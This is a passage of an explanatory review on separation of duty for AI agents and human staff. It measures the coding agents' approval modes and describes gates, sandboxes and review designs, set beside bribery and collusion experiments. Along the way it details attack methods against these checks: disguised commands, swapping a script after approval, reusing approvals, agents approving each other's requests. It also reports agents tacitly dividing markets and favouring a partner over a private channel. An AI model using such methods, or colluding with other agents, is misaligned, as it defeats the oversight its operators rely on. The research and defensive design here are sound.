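In the paper's example, a bank's case handler wants to compensate a client. If that payment is the only outcome on the list, the numbers are:

| Who may do what | Minimal sufficient coalitions | System authority | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can pay | none | 0 | undefined |
| The case handler can pay | {case handler} | 1 | 1 |
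| The case handler requests, a reviewer approves | {case handler, reviewer} | 1 | 2 |

Adding the reviewer leaves system authority at 1, because the client can still get the money, but paying now takes two principals. Authority separation is the size of the smallest coalition that can pay, so it drops back to 1 if the case handler can also pay through an old interface that bypasses the reviewer, however carefully the reviewer reads the requests it receives. The static policy described earlier is meant to require a smallest coalition of at least k, but here the researchers test whether a working system achieves this.

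### Three coding agents

The researchers applied the method to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. Their list of 599 outcomes includes reading private files, granting access to accounts, and deploying software. They studied each product's source code and carried out the operations in test environments, supplying any approvals themselves. The results therefore show who has to take part, but they don't measure how often a reviewer would approve.

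The 13 configurations gave these results:

| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Unreachable | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
| Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
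| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
| Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
| Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

Codex has two approval modes. In Ask, the user approves risky requests, and in Auto, a reviewer model called Guardian does. In both modes, 279 of the 597 reachable outcomes need a second principal's approval. Full Access makes only two more outcomes reachable. Its main effect is to let the agent reach those 279 without that approval.

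OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent can still run commands, which can also change files. Plan and Build modes therefore reach the same 537 outcomes, and a single principal can bring about every one of them. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the command tool, which cuts the reachable outcomes from 552 to 76.

Gemini CLI's other three modes differ in how often the user has to confirm an action. Turning on the model reviewer in Default mode raises authority separation from 1.857 to 2.837 without making anything unreachable. In Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user, the reviewer raises it from 1.013 to 1.993, and nearly every outcome then depends on the agent and the reviewer model, with no person involved.

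### Replication and separation

Suppose agent A can delete a database, and the company adds agent B with the same permissions. The minimal sufficient coalitions are now {A} and {B}, so either agent can delete the database alone. *AuthorityLens* calls this replication. If the company instead adds a reviewer R whose approval A needs, the only minimal sufficient coalition is {A, R}, which is separation. Both setups have two agents, but an attacker can delete the database by hijacking either agent under replication, while hijacking A alone is not enough under separation.

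Many of the helper agents in the study are copies of the main assistant. Codex's helpers inherit the main assistant's permissions. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking around a codebase, but it can bring about all 537 outcomes on its own. Gemini CLI's Investigator is a partial exception because it can only read.

A third measure makes the difference visible. For each outcome, a principal scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. The principal's overall score is the average over the whole list. For Codex's assistant in Ask mode this is

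(318 × 1 + 279 × ½) / 599 = 0.764.

When an assistant that scores 0.764 starts copies of itself, each copy also scores 0.764, and the original's score doesn't fall, because the copies take nothing away from it. A required reviewer does lower the score. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, model review cuts the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

Reviewers may also be able to act themselves. Codex's Guardian can run commands to inspect what it is reviewing, under settings meant to be read-only. The researchers found that it can bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. Most of these are reads, but 27 change things such as the state of a terminal session. Someone who hijacks Guardian therefore gains these abilities as well as control over its reviews.

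### Why a higher average may not be safer

Codex's Ask and Auto modes have the same numbers, although one relies on a person for review and the other on a model. The measure counts a reviewer as a full principal, even one who approves everything, and the researchers note that people accept most permission prompts. It also doesn't account for whether a reviewer model would make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews.

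It also gives every outcome equal weight and examines each one separately, so it doesn't show which sequences are dangerous. As with static policies, someone still has to identify those. Once someone has, the results allow a rough inference about them. If Codex's assistant can bring about each step alone, it can usually bring about the whole sequence alone. If one step is among the 279, the sequence needs a second principal, but that principal may see only a request for that one step, which looks innocent on its own.

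A company worried about harmful composites may gain more from one well-placed reviewer than from high average authority separation. A reviewer who must approve every transfer of data out of the company, and who sees where the data came from, can stop many harmful sequences. A reviewer who approves hundreds of file reads raises the average more but may stop fewer harmful sequences.

### A gate between the agent and the computer

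The second party doesn't have to be a person or a model. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, puts ordinary software between an agent and the operating system, and divides the work into four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate, a program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
- The executor carries out approved actions after checking the approval again.
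- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

Jing assumes that the agent is the attacker, or that an attacker has taken it over through prompt injection. The agent can submit anything but can't alter the gate, the rules or the log. The main test used 117 forbidden commands, disguised so that a simple text rule might miss them, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way.

| Set-up | Attacks let through (%) |
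|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3 |
| A gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6 |
| The full four-role design | 30.8 |
| The same, in an operating-system sandbox | 7.7 |

The last step, a sandbox, limits which files a program may touch, whoever approved the program. It is not separation of duty, because it closes attack routes instead of requiring another party. The simple gate stopped 64 attacks, the rest of the design another 15, and the sandbox 27 more.

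The 7.7 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 with usable results took effect, or 7.6 percent. The match is partly luck, because the simulation had predicted 3.0 percent for those 66, and none of the five commands it had predicted would succeed did so. One of the five commands that took effect was a genuine escape, deleting a file on another disk.

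The finished system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1 percent). The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its boundaries were narrower. Better coordination between the two might allow some of these tasks to go through.

For comparison, Jing told three models to get explicit approval before any dangerous action and gave them 59 of the disguised commands. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra all of them. But Jing counts a request for approval as letting the command through, even though the models were told to ask, because an unsupervised agent might approve its own request. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how these models would do with an attentive person answering. A firmer result is that the models were inconsistent when asked about the same case five times. They gave the same answer every time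 in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases, whereas fixed rules always give the same answer.

Jing's tests cover forbidden actions, not harmful combinations of allowed ones. To catch those, the gate would have to check the log, which at first lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once. The loss was 9.66 percent with two programs and 31.32 percent with eight. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns writing to the log.

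### What exactly the reviewer approved

An approval is worth little if the agent can change the action afterwards. In the first version of Jing's system, the gate approved a description of the action, which left room for a swap:

1. The agent writes a harmless script and asks to run it.
2. The gate approves.
3. The agent replaces the contents of the script.
4. The executor finds a valid approval for that script and runs the new contents.

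In a live test, two of seven attacks of this kind deleted a decoy file. As a remedy, the gate records the approved file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The executor recomputes the hash just before running the file and compares the two. Adding the executor's check raised the share of blocked changes from 61.3 to 90.3 percent. It made no difference to the disguised commands, because those don't change after approval.

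The approval must also work only once. If an agent can reuse permission to pay an invoice, one approval lets it pay the same invoice ten times. An early version of the system blocked 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100 percent. The executor records each use itself because, if a separate program had that job and failed, the approval would stay valid. Jing found both the reuse flaw and the swap by running attacks, after reviewing the design had revealed neither.

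An unchanged script can still do something new if it calls a script that has changed. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *L3M*, which describes a system they built at Amazon for running agents. An agent may edit a file of build commands, but only a person can approve it. The approval covers the hashes of that file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, so editing any of them cancels the approval. The agent also can't add its own instructions when it runs the approved file.

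### Writing without running

L3M follows two rules. Whoever can write something that takes effect may not also authorise it, and a process that can read private data may not also send it. Eisenach and colleagues show how to split software development between two agents on this basis:

| Stage | Agent | Can read | Network | Can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | builder | public lists of required packages | yes | a store of downloads |
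| Build | builder | the private source code | no | the finished program |
| Run | runner | the finished program | no | a new output folder |

An attacker who hijacks the builder can produce a harmful program but can't start it, while one who hijacks the runner can start the program but can't change it. However, building software can itself run code, so the build stage needs its own sandbox.

Splitting the building and running of a program between agents does not ensure that anyone inspects it. The agent or person in charge gives the runner the program and its hash. The hash proves that the program is the one the builder made, but not that it is safe. If nobody inspects the program, an honest runner will run a harmful one, much as an honest colleague in Accounts pays a false invoice because the records match.

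Who creates the two agents also matters. L3M never lets an agent give a new agent more authority than it has itself, and Eisenach and colleagues proved that the checking code enforces this rule. An agent that can create both the builder and the runner must therefore hold the permissions of both. By the measure in *AuthorityLens*, that parent may be able to do the whole job alone. If so, the division protects the company from a hijacked builder or runner but not from a hijacked parent. A person can avoid this problem by creating both agents directly.

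The second rule leads to a similar division for research. A private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, while a researcher agent can search the web but can't see the code. The private agent sends the researcher questions by internal mail. If those messages total k bytes, the researcher can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however much it sends out. This holds only if the messages have a fixed length and the agents can't signal in other ways, such as message timing. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on k. The bound is more useful for bulk data than for passwords, since one 200-byte question can hold twelve 128-bit encryption keys.

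These two divisions are optional. L3M still allows a person to give one agent access to both the source code and the network.

### Writing without publishing

Agents also act on documents, such as a company's purchasing policy. An agent that could write and publish that policy might raise its own spending limit and then buy something within the new limit. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store that can prevent this. In its "governed" mode, every new version starts as a draft that agents can't use, and someone other than its author has to publish it. Even people whose job is to approve documents can't publish their own drafts. The server enforces the rule, so a modified app can't get round it.

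The default mode has no such rule and makes new documents available to agents immediately. Even in governed mode, the rule compares the publisher only with the author of the version being published. As stated, it would let someone write version 3, have a colleague correct a comma to create version 4, and then publish version 4. Sulpovar and colleagues also rely on other safeguards to deal with reviewers who approve false information and attackers who impersonate a reviewer.

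### When agents approve each other

Jing quotes a warning from the company Kovrr that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". For instance, an agent might start a second agent and have it approve the request. Jing did not study collusion between agents.

Jing's gate is less exposed to this because it follows fixed rules and the agent can't create another gate. Designs in which a model gives the approval need similar protection, so the company should choose the reviewer, and the agent under review should not be able to create, instruct or replace it. The reviewer should also have little power of its own. L3M's reviewer model has no tools, unlike Codex's Guardian. If L3M's agent and reviewer still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides. Eisenach and colleagues warn that the reviewer depends partly on the agent's stated reasons, which may leave out where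 a piece of data came from.

### Limits that several agents share

Separate permissions for each agent can fail even when every agent obeys them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item. The main agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one, and together they buy two. To prevent this, both agents must draw on the same allowance, which the system checks and reserves in a single operation.

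When a shop doesn't respond, the purchase may or may not have gone through. Releasing the reserved allowance risks a second purchase, while holding it may block useful work. Ordinary software attaches the same identifier to each retry so the shop can recognise a repeat. But an agent may respond to the delay by splitting the order or trying another shop, and the identifiers no longer match.

The same gap exists between tasks. Wei and Xiong point out that a user who divides a goal into n tasks, each with its own budget B, can spend n × B. Twenty tasks with $50 each allow $1,000. They prove that one budget per principal, shared across all its tasks, closes the gap if the system reserves money in the same indivisible way and always has access to the shared record. The company must also know which tasks belong to the same principal.

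A request can also lose its restrictions as it passes between systems. Suppose a user approves sending a summary to Alice, and the system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service checks the credential correctly and delivers the summary to Bob. Wei and Xiong note that MCP and A2A, the two main protocols agents use to call tools and each other, have no built-in fields for such restrictions. Zhou and Zhang add that restrictions can also be lost when an agent summarizes an approval, for example by shortening "approved for Alice" to "approved".

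Bounded Agents, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, much as dynamic separation of duty does with its forbidden sets. Its guarantee holds only if someone has written adequate restrictions and the system decides on one request at a time.

Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with a list of five things they think agents' permissions should cover: what a task allows, what the agent plans to do, what it delegates, where data goes, and what has already happened. No system covered all five. Their own model is designed to, but they have not measured it in use. Zhou and Zhang argue that benchmarks should examine permissions that agents hold but never use, and permissions that change partway through a task, because a normal successful run can hide problems with either. *AuthorityLens* partly meets the first need by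 measuring what agents could do, but the rules in each of its configurations are fixed, so it does not test permissions that change during a task.

Wei and Xiong would let agents read data and make reversible changes under a standing permission. Payments, disclosures and physical actions would need separation of duty and fresh approval from a person. This reserves human attention for steps that nobody can undo.

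## Collusion among people

Separation of duty relies on a dishonest employee finding it risky to recruit a partner. Requiring k people to complete a purchase prevents any k−1 of them from stealing, but provides no guarantee if k people collude.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks facing a bank cashier who needs a colleague to approve a fraudulent payment. An honest colleague may report the cashier, while a dishonest one may keep all the money, and the cashier can't sue for a share. The colleagues most willing to join may also be the most likely to cheat a partner. Criminals have some ways around this, such as exchanging compromising information so that each can harm the other.

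### What fraud investigators find

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases from its members. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases (%) | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
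|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18 | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31 | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

In about half of these cases people had found partners, but many of the partners were outsiders. When ACFE asked who else took part, 48 percent of the answers were other employees, 29 percent were vendors and 11 percent were customers. A vendor who pays a kickback counts as a second perpetrator, even though the company never relied on that vendor to check anyone. Corruption featured in 45 percent of all the cases, and it often needs two people because one pays the bribe and the other takes it.

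These figures can't show how often separation deters fraud, because investigators don't hear about thefts that clerks considered and abandoned. For example, investigators might find 100 lone frauds at companies that don't separate duties and 100 two-person frauds at companies that do, so that half the cases involve collusion. If 1,000 clerks at the companies with separated duties had wanted to steal, and each needed a partner who wasn't among them, separation stopped 900 of them. If only 110 had wanted to, it stopped 10. The investigators' statistics would be the same in both cases. Undetected frauds add to the uncertainty, since collusion can make a fraud harder to detect, because a checker who has joined it won't report it, or easier, because more people might talk.

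The larger losses in group frauds are also only weak evidence that collusion itself makes fraud more costly. ACFE plausibly suggests that several people can get round controls more easily, but seniority may explain much of the difference. The median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners or executives and $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. A 2016 analysis of 750 fraudsters by the accounting firm KPMG, which Andrighetto and colleagues cite, found that those who colluded tended to be more senior. A big theft may also require more people, and a company that has lost millions has more reason to pay for an investigation that finds every accomplice.

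### Two officials instead of one

In experiments, researchers can count the corrupt deals that people turn down as well as those they make. Several experiments have tested the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to agree to a decision.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) ran a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich. In each round, a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour that gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to charity. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

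In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The honest option then won unless both supported the corrupt one, so either official could veto the corrupt option.

Lone officials completed 25 percent of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47 percent when each official received the full bribe and 42 percent when they split it. If two officials had each agreed a quarter of the time, independently of each other, both would have agreed only about 6 percent of the time. Bribers also offered an average of 4.15 units to officials who had to split the money, compared with about 3.2 to a lone official.

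Schikora attributes the increase to pairs understanding better than lone officials how to make money over ten rounds. An official earns most in any single round by taking the bribe and skipping the favour, but then the briber has little reason to pay again. Pairs were more likely than lone officials to grant favours in return for large bribes. Some of the lone officials' apparent honesty therefore came from taking bribes without granting the favour. This makes the result less worrying for a company whose checkers would otherwise be honest, but more worrying for one whose dishonest employees deal with the same supplier every week. The sample was also smaller than it sounds, because the 192 people formed only 64 separate groups.

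Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared individuals with groups in Germany and China. The data record by Li, Bühren and Frank (2015), *Converted data*, lists 504 students from the universities of Kassel and Nankai. Groups of three played the briber or the official, and their members could talk but had to agree on a decision. In both countries, groups were more corrupt than individuals in either role, except that German women behaved less corruptly in groups than alone. In China, mixed groups were more inclined to corruption than single-sex groups, so the German pattern is not a general guide to choosing honest committees.

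Two other experiments favour the four-eyes principle. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two bribers to agree before they could pay an official. This made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the principle reduced corruption by making the outcome of an offer less certain. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe an official would accept.

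Communication may explain the conflicting results. The pairs and groups that became more corrupt could talk to each other, while the two bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment could not. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, varied only communication. In this student project with 177 participants in Passau, a bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

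| | No chat (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An individual official accepted | 50 | 52 |
| Both accepted | 25 | 41 |
| Both refused | 25 | 38 |
| They disagreed | 50 | 21 |

Without chat, the officials' decisions were like two independent coin tosses. Chat hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made their decisions match more often. Because a bribe succeeded only if both accepted, more bribes succeeded. If either official could have approved a payment alone, the same change would have reduced the share of offers that succeeded from 75 to 62 percent.

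This is a useful explanation, but the experiment was small and the stakes were trivial. Participants received snacks instead of their winnings, and the harm to society was a torn-up blank sheet of paper. The statistical test also treated 178 bribes as independent, although each person played five rounds.

In the experiments by Schikora and Horten, an official could veto a bribe but could not report the other official. But in the purchase fraud, a clerk who proposes a false delivery receipt risks dismissal if the warehouse clerk tells a manager. Separation of duty relies mainly on that risk, which the experiments leave out.

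### Lying together

A partner can also make dishonesty easier by benefiting from it. In Weisel and Shalvi (2015), *The collaborative roots of corruption*, two people each rolled a die in private. The first reported a number, and the second saw this report before rolling and reporting. If the reported numbers matched, each person earned that number in euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest players would match in 16.7 percent of rounds.

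Twenty pairs played 20 rounds each and reported a match in 81.5 percent of rounds. Half of the second players reported a match in every round. People who played both parts alone reported a match in 55 percent of rounds, so they also lied often, but less often than pairs did.

How the players were paid mattered a great deal. When the second player earned a fixed one euro, matches fell to 41.5 percent. Fixing the first player's pay had almost the same effect, although only the second player could create a match. A company can apply this by not tying a checker's bonus to the number of purchases that go through. This won't remove the problem, since many second players still lied when only their partner gained.

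In a further experiment with 236 people in Britain, Weisel and Shalvi again found more matches when both players' pay depended on them. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (*The collaborative roots of corruption?*, 2017) repeated the version in which both players profit. They found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 kinds of task. They found more joint dishonesty when financial incentives were high, when the study took place in a laboratory, and when the lie harmed no third party. A large fraud in a company offers a high reward, but it takes place outside a laboratory and has a victim, so the 81.5 percent figure is probably a poor guide to how many pairs of clerks would steal.

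The dice players also had no reason to fear that a partner would betray them. Andrighetto and colleagues added that risk in an experiment with 378 students in Rome. Players could stay out and earn 2 units, or enter and be the first or second to report a die roll. Matching reports paid each player the number reported. But if the second player reported exactly one less, that player took the sum of both numbers and the first got nothing. After a first report of six, the second player could earn 6 by also reporting six, or 11 by betraying the partner and reporting five.

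The students played 30 rounds in groups of six. In one version, everyone saw the numbers that all active members had reported in the previous round. In the other two, players saw only their current partner's last report, and one of these versions also showed a symbol that identified the partner.

| What players learned | Both reported six (%) | Second player cheated the first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last report | 38.8 | 31.2 |
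| The partner's last report and symbol | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| The partner's last report only | 9.0 | 37.4 |

When players had more limited information, second players reported fewer sixes than they had when rolling alone, so the risk of betrayal held back dishonesty. It no longer did so when the information was public and players could see who was willing to report high numbers, which helped them choose partners. By chance, the students in the public version had cheated more in an earlier test, but the difference between the versions remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

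The students who had lied most when alone were also more likely to cheat their partners. This supports the idea that willing accomplices are often unreliable. It also suggests that a company makes collusion easier if it lets staff see which colleagues approve almost anything.

### Why a supervisor may side with the worker

A person whose job is to check someone else can take a bribe to keep quiet about what they find. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this problem with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether a job is easy or hard, but the owner sees only the output. On an easy job, the worker can make little effort, claim it was hard and collect the pay for a hard job. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how hard the job is, which they can hide but can't forge.

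Suppose a worker gains $100 by pretending that an easy job is hard. If the supervisor finds proof that the job is easy, the worker will pay up to $100 to keep it from the owner. A supervisor on a flat salary gains nothing by reporting the proof, so he is better off taking any bribe. If the proof shows that the job is hard, the worker has no reason to offer a bribe, because he wants the owner to see it.

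To prevent the deal, the owner must make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe. Later versions of the model add that a secret payment may lose some of its value, for example because the worker has to pay in favours instead of cash. Let G be what the worker gains from silence and λ the value to the supervisor of each dollar the worker gives up. The reward R must then satisfy

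R ≥ λG.

If λ is 0.6, the reward has to be at least $60. If half of all jobs are easy and the supervisor finds proof in 40 percent of those, he or she finds proof in 20 percent of all jobs. A supervisor who was honest without a reward would then save the owner an average of $20 a job. The rewards cost an average of $12 a job, leaving a saving of $8. If bribes lose none of their value, the rewards use up the whole $20.

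The owner can recover some of this by cutting the supervisor's salary, since the supervisor now expects to earn rewards. But Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk and wants extra pay to accept an income that depends on finding proof, so preventing collusion still costs the owner money. The owner can also shrink G by making the worker's pay depend less on output, though the worker then has less reason to make an effort. When buying goods, a company might limit the value of each order. A lower limit reduces the most a thief can offer a checker, and therefore the reward the company needs to pay.

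A bribe can be goodwill instead of money. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023), people reported their own performance on a task and could cheat for financial gain, while a leader chose whether to check the report. People rated leaders who checked less often as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, leaders gained this goodwill when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it was at the leader's expense. A supervisor may therefore stop checking just to get on with the staff, without discussing a deal.

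### Rewards for reporting

Tirole's argument favours paying people who report fraud, and some evidence suggests that people bribe less when they expect to be reported. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, tested this with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, which the researchers attribute to participants' belief that the monitor would expose them. This supports having someone who is likely to report, but it doesn't show how large a reward would persuade an accomplice to do so.

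Evidence from companies on whistleblower rewards is less clear. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in the ACFE cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Only 14 percent of the organisations offered rewards. The median loss was $100,000 at those organisations and $108,000 at the others, the smallest difference for any of the 18 controls ACFE examined. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations with rewards, compared with 12 months at the others. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, perhaps partly because well-run companies have more controls and also lose less for other reasons. Rewards could also expose large frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would raise the median loss among detected cases even if total losses fell.

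Leib suggests that companies forgive whistleblowers for their own part in a fraud. Any accomplice could then become a witness, so a clerk has to worry about being reported even by a partner who has agreed to take part. But leniency can backfire, because an accomplice who can confess without punishment can threaten to do so to make the other person keep a corrupt promise. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* criticizes anti-corruption practices that can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive, and gives leniency as one of six examples.

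Rewards also give people a reason to invent or provoke wrongdoing, which Tirole rules out in his model by assuming that nobody can forge proof. A company should therefore pay for evidence it can check, such as a receipt for goods that never arrived, not for an accusation alone.

### Rotation

Rotating staff between jobs breaks up established partnerships. In a 2004 experiment by the economist Klaus Abbink, bribery was less common when bribers and officials changed partners every round than when they stayed in the same pairs. An official who will never meet a briber again has less reason to return a favour, and the briber has less reason to trust the official.

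Among the ACFE cases, organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 at those without. Their frauds lasted 8 months instead of 12. The gap in losses is much larger than for rewards, while the gap in duration is the same. The figures have the same weakness, because organisations with these practices may differ in other ways. Only 27 percent of the organisations had either practice, and only 8 percent of those with fewer than 100 employees did.

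Rotation and compulsory holidays can also expose a fraud even when they don't stop people from colluding. A replacement taking over the accounts may find an invoice that the usual clerk hid. This works only if the replacement has the time and knowledge to examine the records. Frequent moves can leave a company with checkers who don't understand what they are checking, and each move introduces a dishonest employee to new people who might join in.

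### Choosing the partner at random

Clark and Wilson, whose 1987 paper supplied the purchase example, suggested choosing at random who performs each part of a task. A clerk who has recruited one colleague then can't count on the two of them being assigned to the same task.

Suppose a company has 20 employees, 2 of them corrupt. One of the corrupt employees places a false order, and the system chooses a checker at random from the other 19 employees. The chance that it chooses the second corrupt employee is 1/19, or about 5 percent. If the employee who placed the order could choose the checker and knew whom to ask, the chance would be 100 percent.

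The protection is much weaker if the clerk can keep trying. With a fresh draw each time and no reports of failed approaches, the chance of meeting the other corrupt employee within n tries is

1 − (18/19)ⁿ.

This passes one half at the 13th try. A clerk who places an order every working day would reach the 13th try in less than three weeks.

What happens after a failed approach therefore matters more than the 5 percent. Suppose an honest colleague reports an approach with probability r, and a report ends the clerk's attempts. The clerk then finds the corrupt colleague before being reported with probability 1/(1 + 18r).

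| Share of failed approaches that colleagues report | Chance of finding the partner first (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 100, given enough tries |
| 1 in 18 | 50 |
| 1 in 4 | 18 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| all | 5 |

Even occasional reporting helps a lot, because the clerk has to approach so many honest people. Random choice and rewards for reporting therefore work better together than alone.

This calculation assumes that the two corrupt employees don't know about each other. If they do, the clerk can wait until the system names the other as checker and only then enter the false order, so neither has to approach anyone else who might refuse and report it. To prevent this, the company should make the clerk submit the order before the draw. It should also stop the clerk from cancelling an order and resubmitting it to get a different checker, or at least record such cancellations.

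A false order then reaches an honest checker 18 times out of 19, but the checker still has to notice that the order is false. If honest checkers miss half of the false orders they see, about 53 percent of all false orders will get through despite the random draw.

The numbers also depend heavily on how many employees are corrupt. If 5 out of 20 are corrupt, the clerk has a 21 percent chance of drawing a corrupt partner on each try, and a better than even chance of drawing one within 3 tries. Requiring more people helps if corruption is rare. With 3 corrupt employees out of 20 and two randomly chosen partners, the chance that both partners are corrupt is about 0.6 percent, and the clerk needs 119 tries for a better than even chance of drawing such a pair. But an office with three clerks has too few people for such a draw.

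All these figures are based on the assumption that the number of corrupt employees is fixed before the draw. If a manager can pressure the whole department, or if the possible partners are copies of one AI model, whatever corrupts one may corrupt them all, so drawing a different partner gives little protection.

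## Collusion and shared failure among AI agents

If a company gives the steps of a purchase to separate AI agents, the second agent can fail as a check on the first even if nobody pays a bribe. The ordering agent and the paying agent may cooperate against the company's interest. They may also make the same mistake without communicating, so that the paying agent accepts a false invoice for the same reason the ordering agent did. Or a single agent may control both accounts, so there is no second party. The remedy depends on the cause. A fine might discourage cooperation, for example, but it can't correct a mistake that neither agent has noticed.

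### Agents that cooperate

Researchers have produced collusion between agents by instructing them to collude, by rewarding results that collusion improves, and by merely giving them an opportunity. Experiments in which agents are told to collude show what agents can do, but are a poor guide to what they would do in ordinary work.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents ran rival firms that sold the same two goods. Each round, each firm decided how much of each good to make, and the more the two firms made of a good, the lower its price (a Cournot market). The agents' task was to maximise profit, and nobody told them to collude. They could not message each other, but they saw the quantities, prices and profits of the last 30 rounds and kept notes for themselves.

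Rivals normally keep each other's prices down, but they can escape this by dividing the market, so that each firm sells only one of the goods. The numbers from an earlier experiment by R. Y. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to repeat, show how much there is to gain. The price of a good is 100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. For each good, this gives:

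| | Units from the low-cost firm | Units from the high-cost firm | Price | Each firm's profit per round, both goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| The most profitable division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| What the agents often did | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

Dividing the market well raises each firm's profit by about a quarter. The agents in the earlier experiment divided the market but produced far too much, so by these formulas buyers paid less than they would have under competition and the firms gained nothing.

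Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each good, compared with ordinary competition. With no rules against collusion, 50 percent of the 90 runs reached the top level, "severe", and another 21 percent were "strong". But the score does not account for prices, and its thresholds also class the split of 80 and 5 units as severe. A firm may also specialise because one good is cheaper for it to make, without any understanding with its rival. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents settle into separate markets than that they cheat buyers.

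*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether opportunity alone is enough for agents to collude. The agents share a goal, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients between hospitals. They discuss the task in turn, and then each makes its own choices. In the main test, the researchers gave two of the agents a private channel as well as the public one, without suggesting that they favour each other.

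To detect favouritism in what the agents did, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its own. If the two could each have earned 1 point more and the others 3 points more, the advantage is 2. To detect collusion in what the agents wrote, a judge model scored their messages from 0 to 5. The researchers compared both measures with runs that had no private channel:

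| Change from runs without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and an instruction to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

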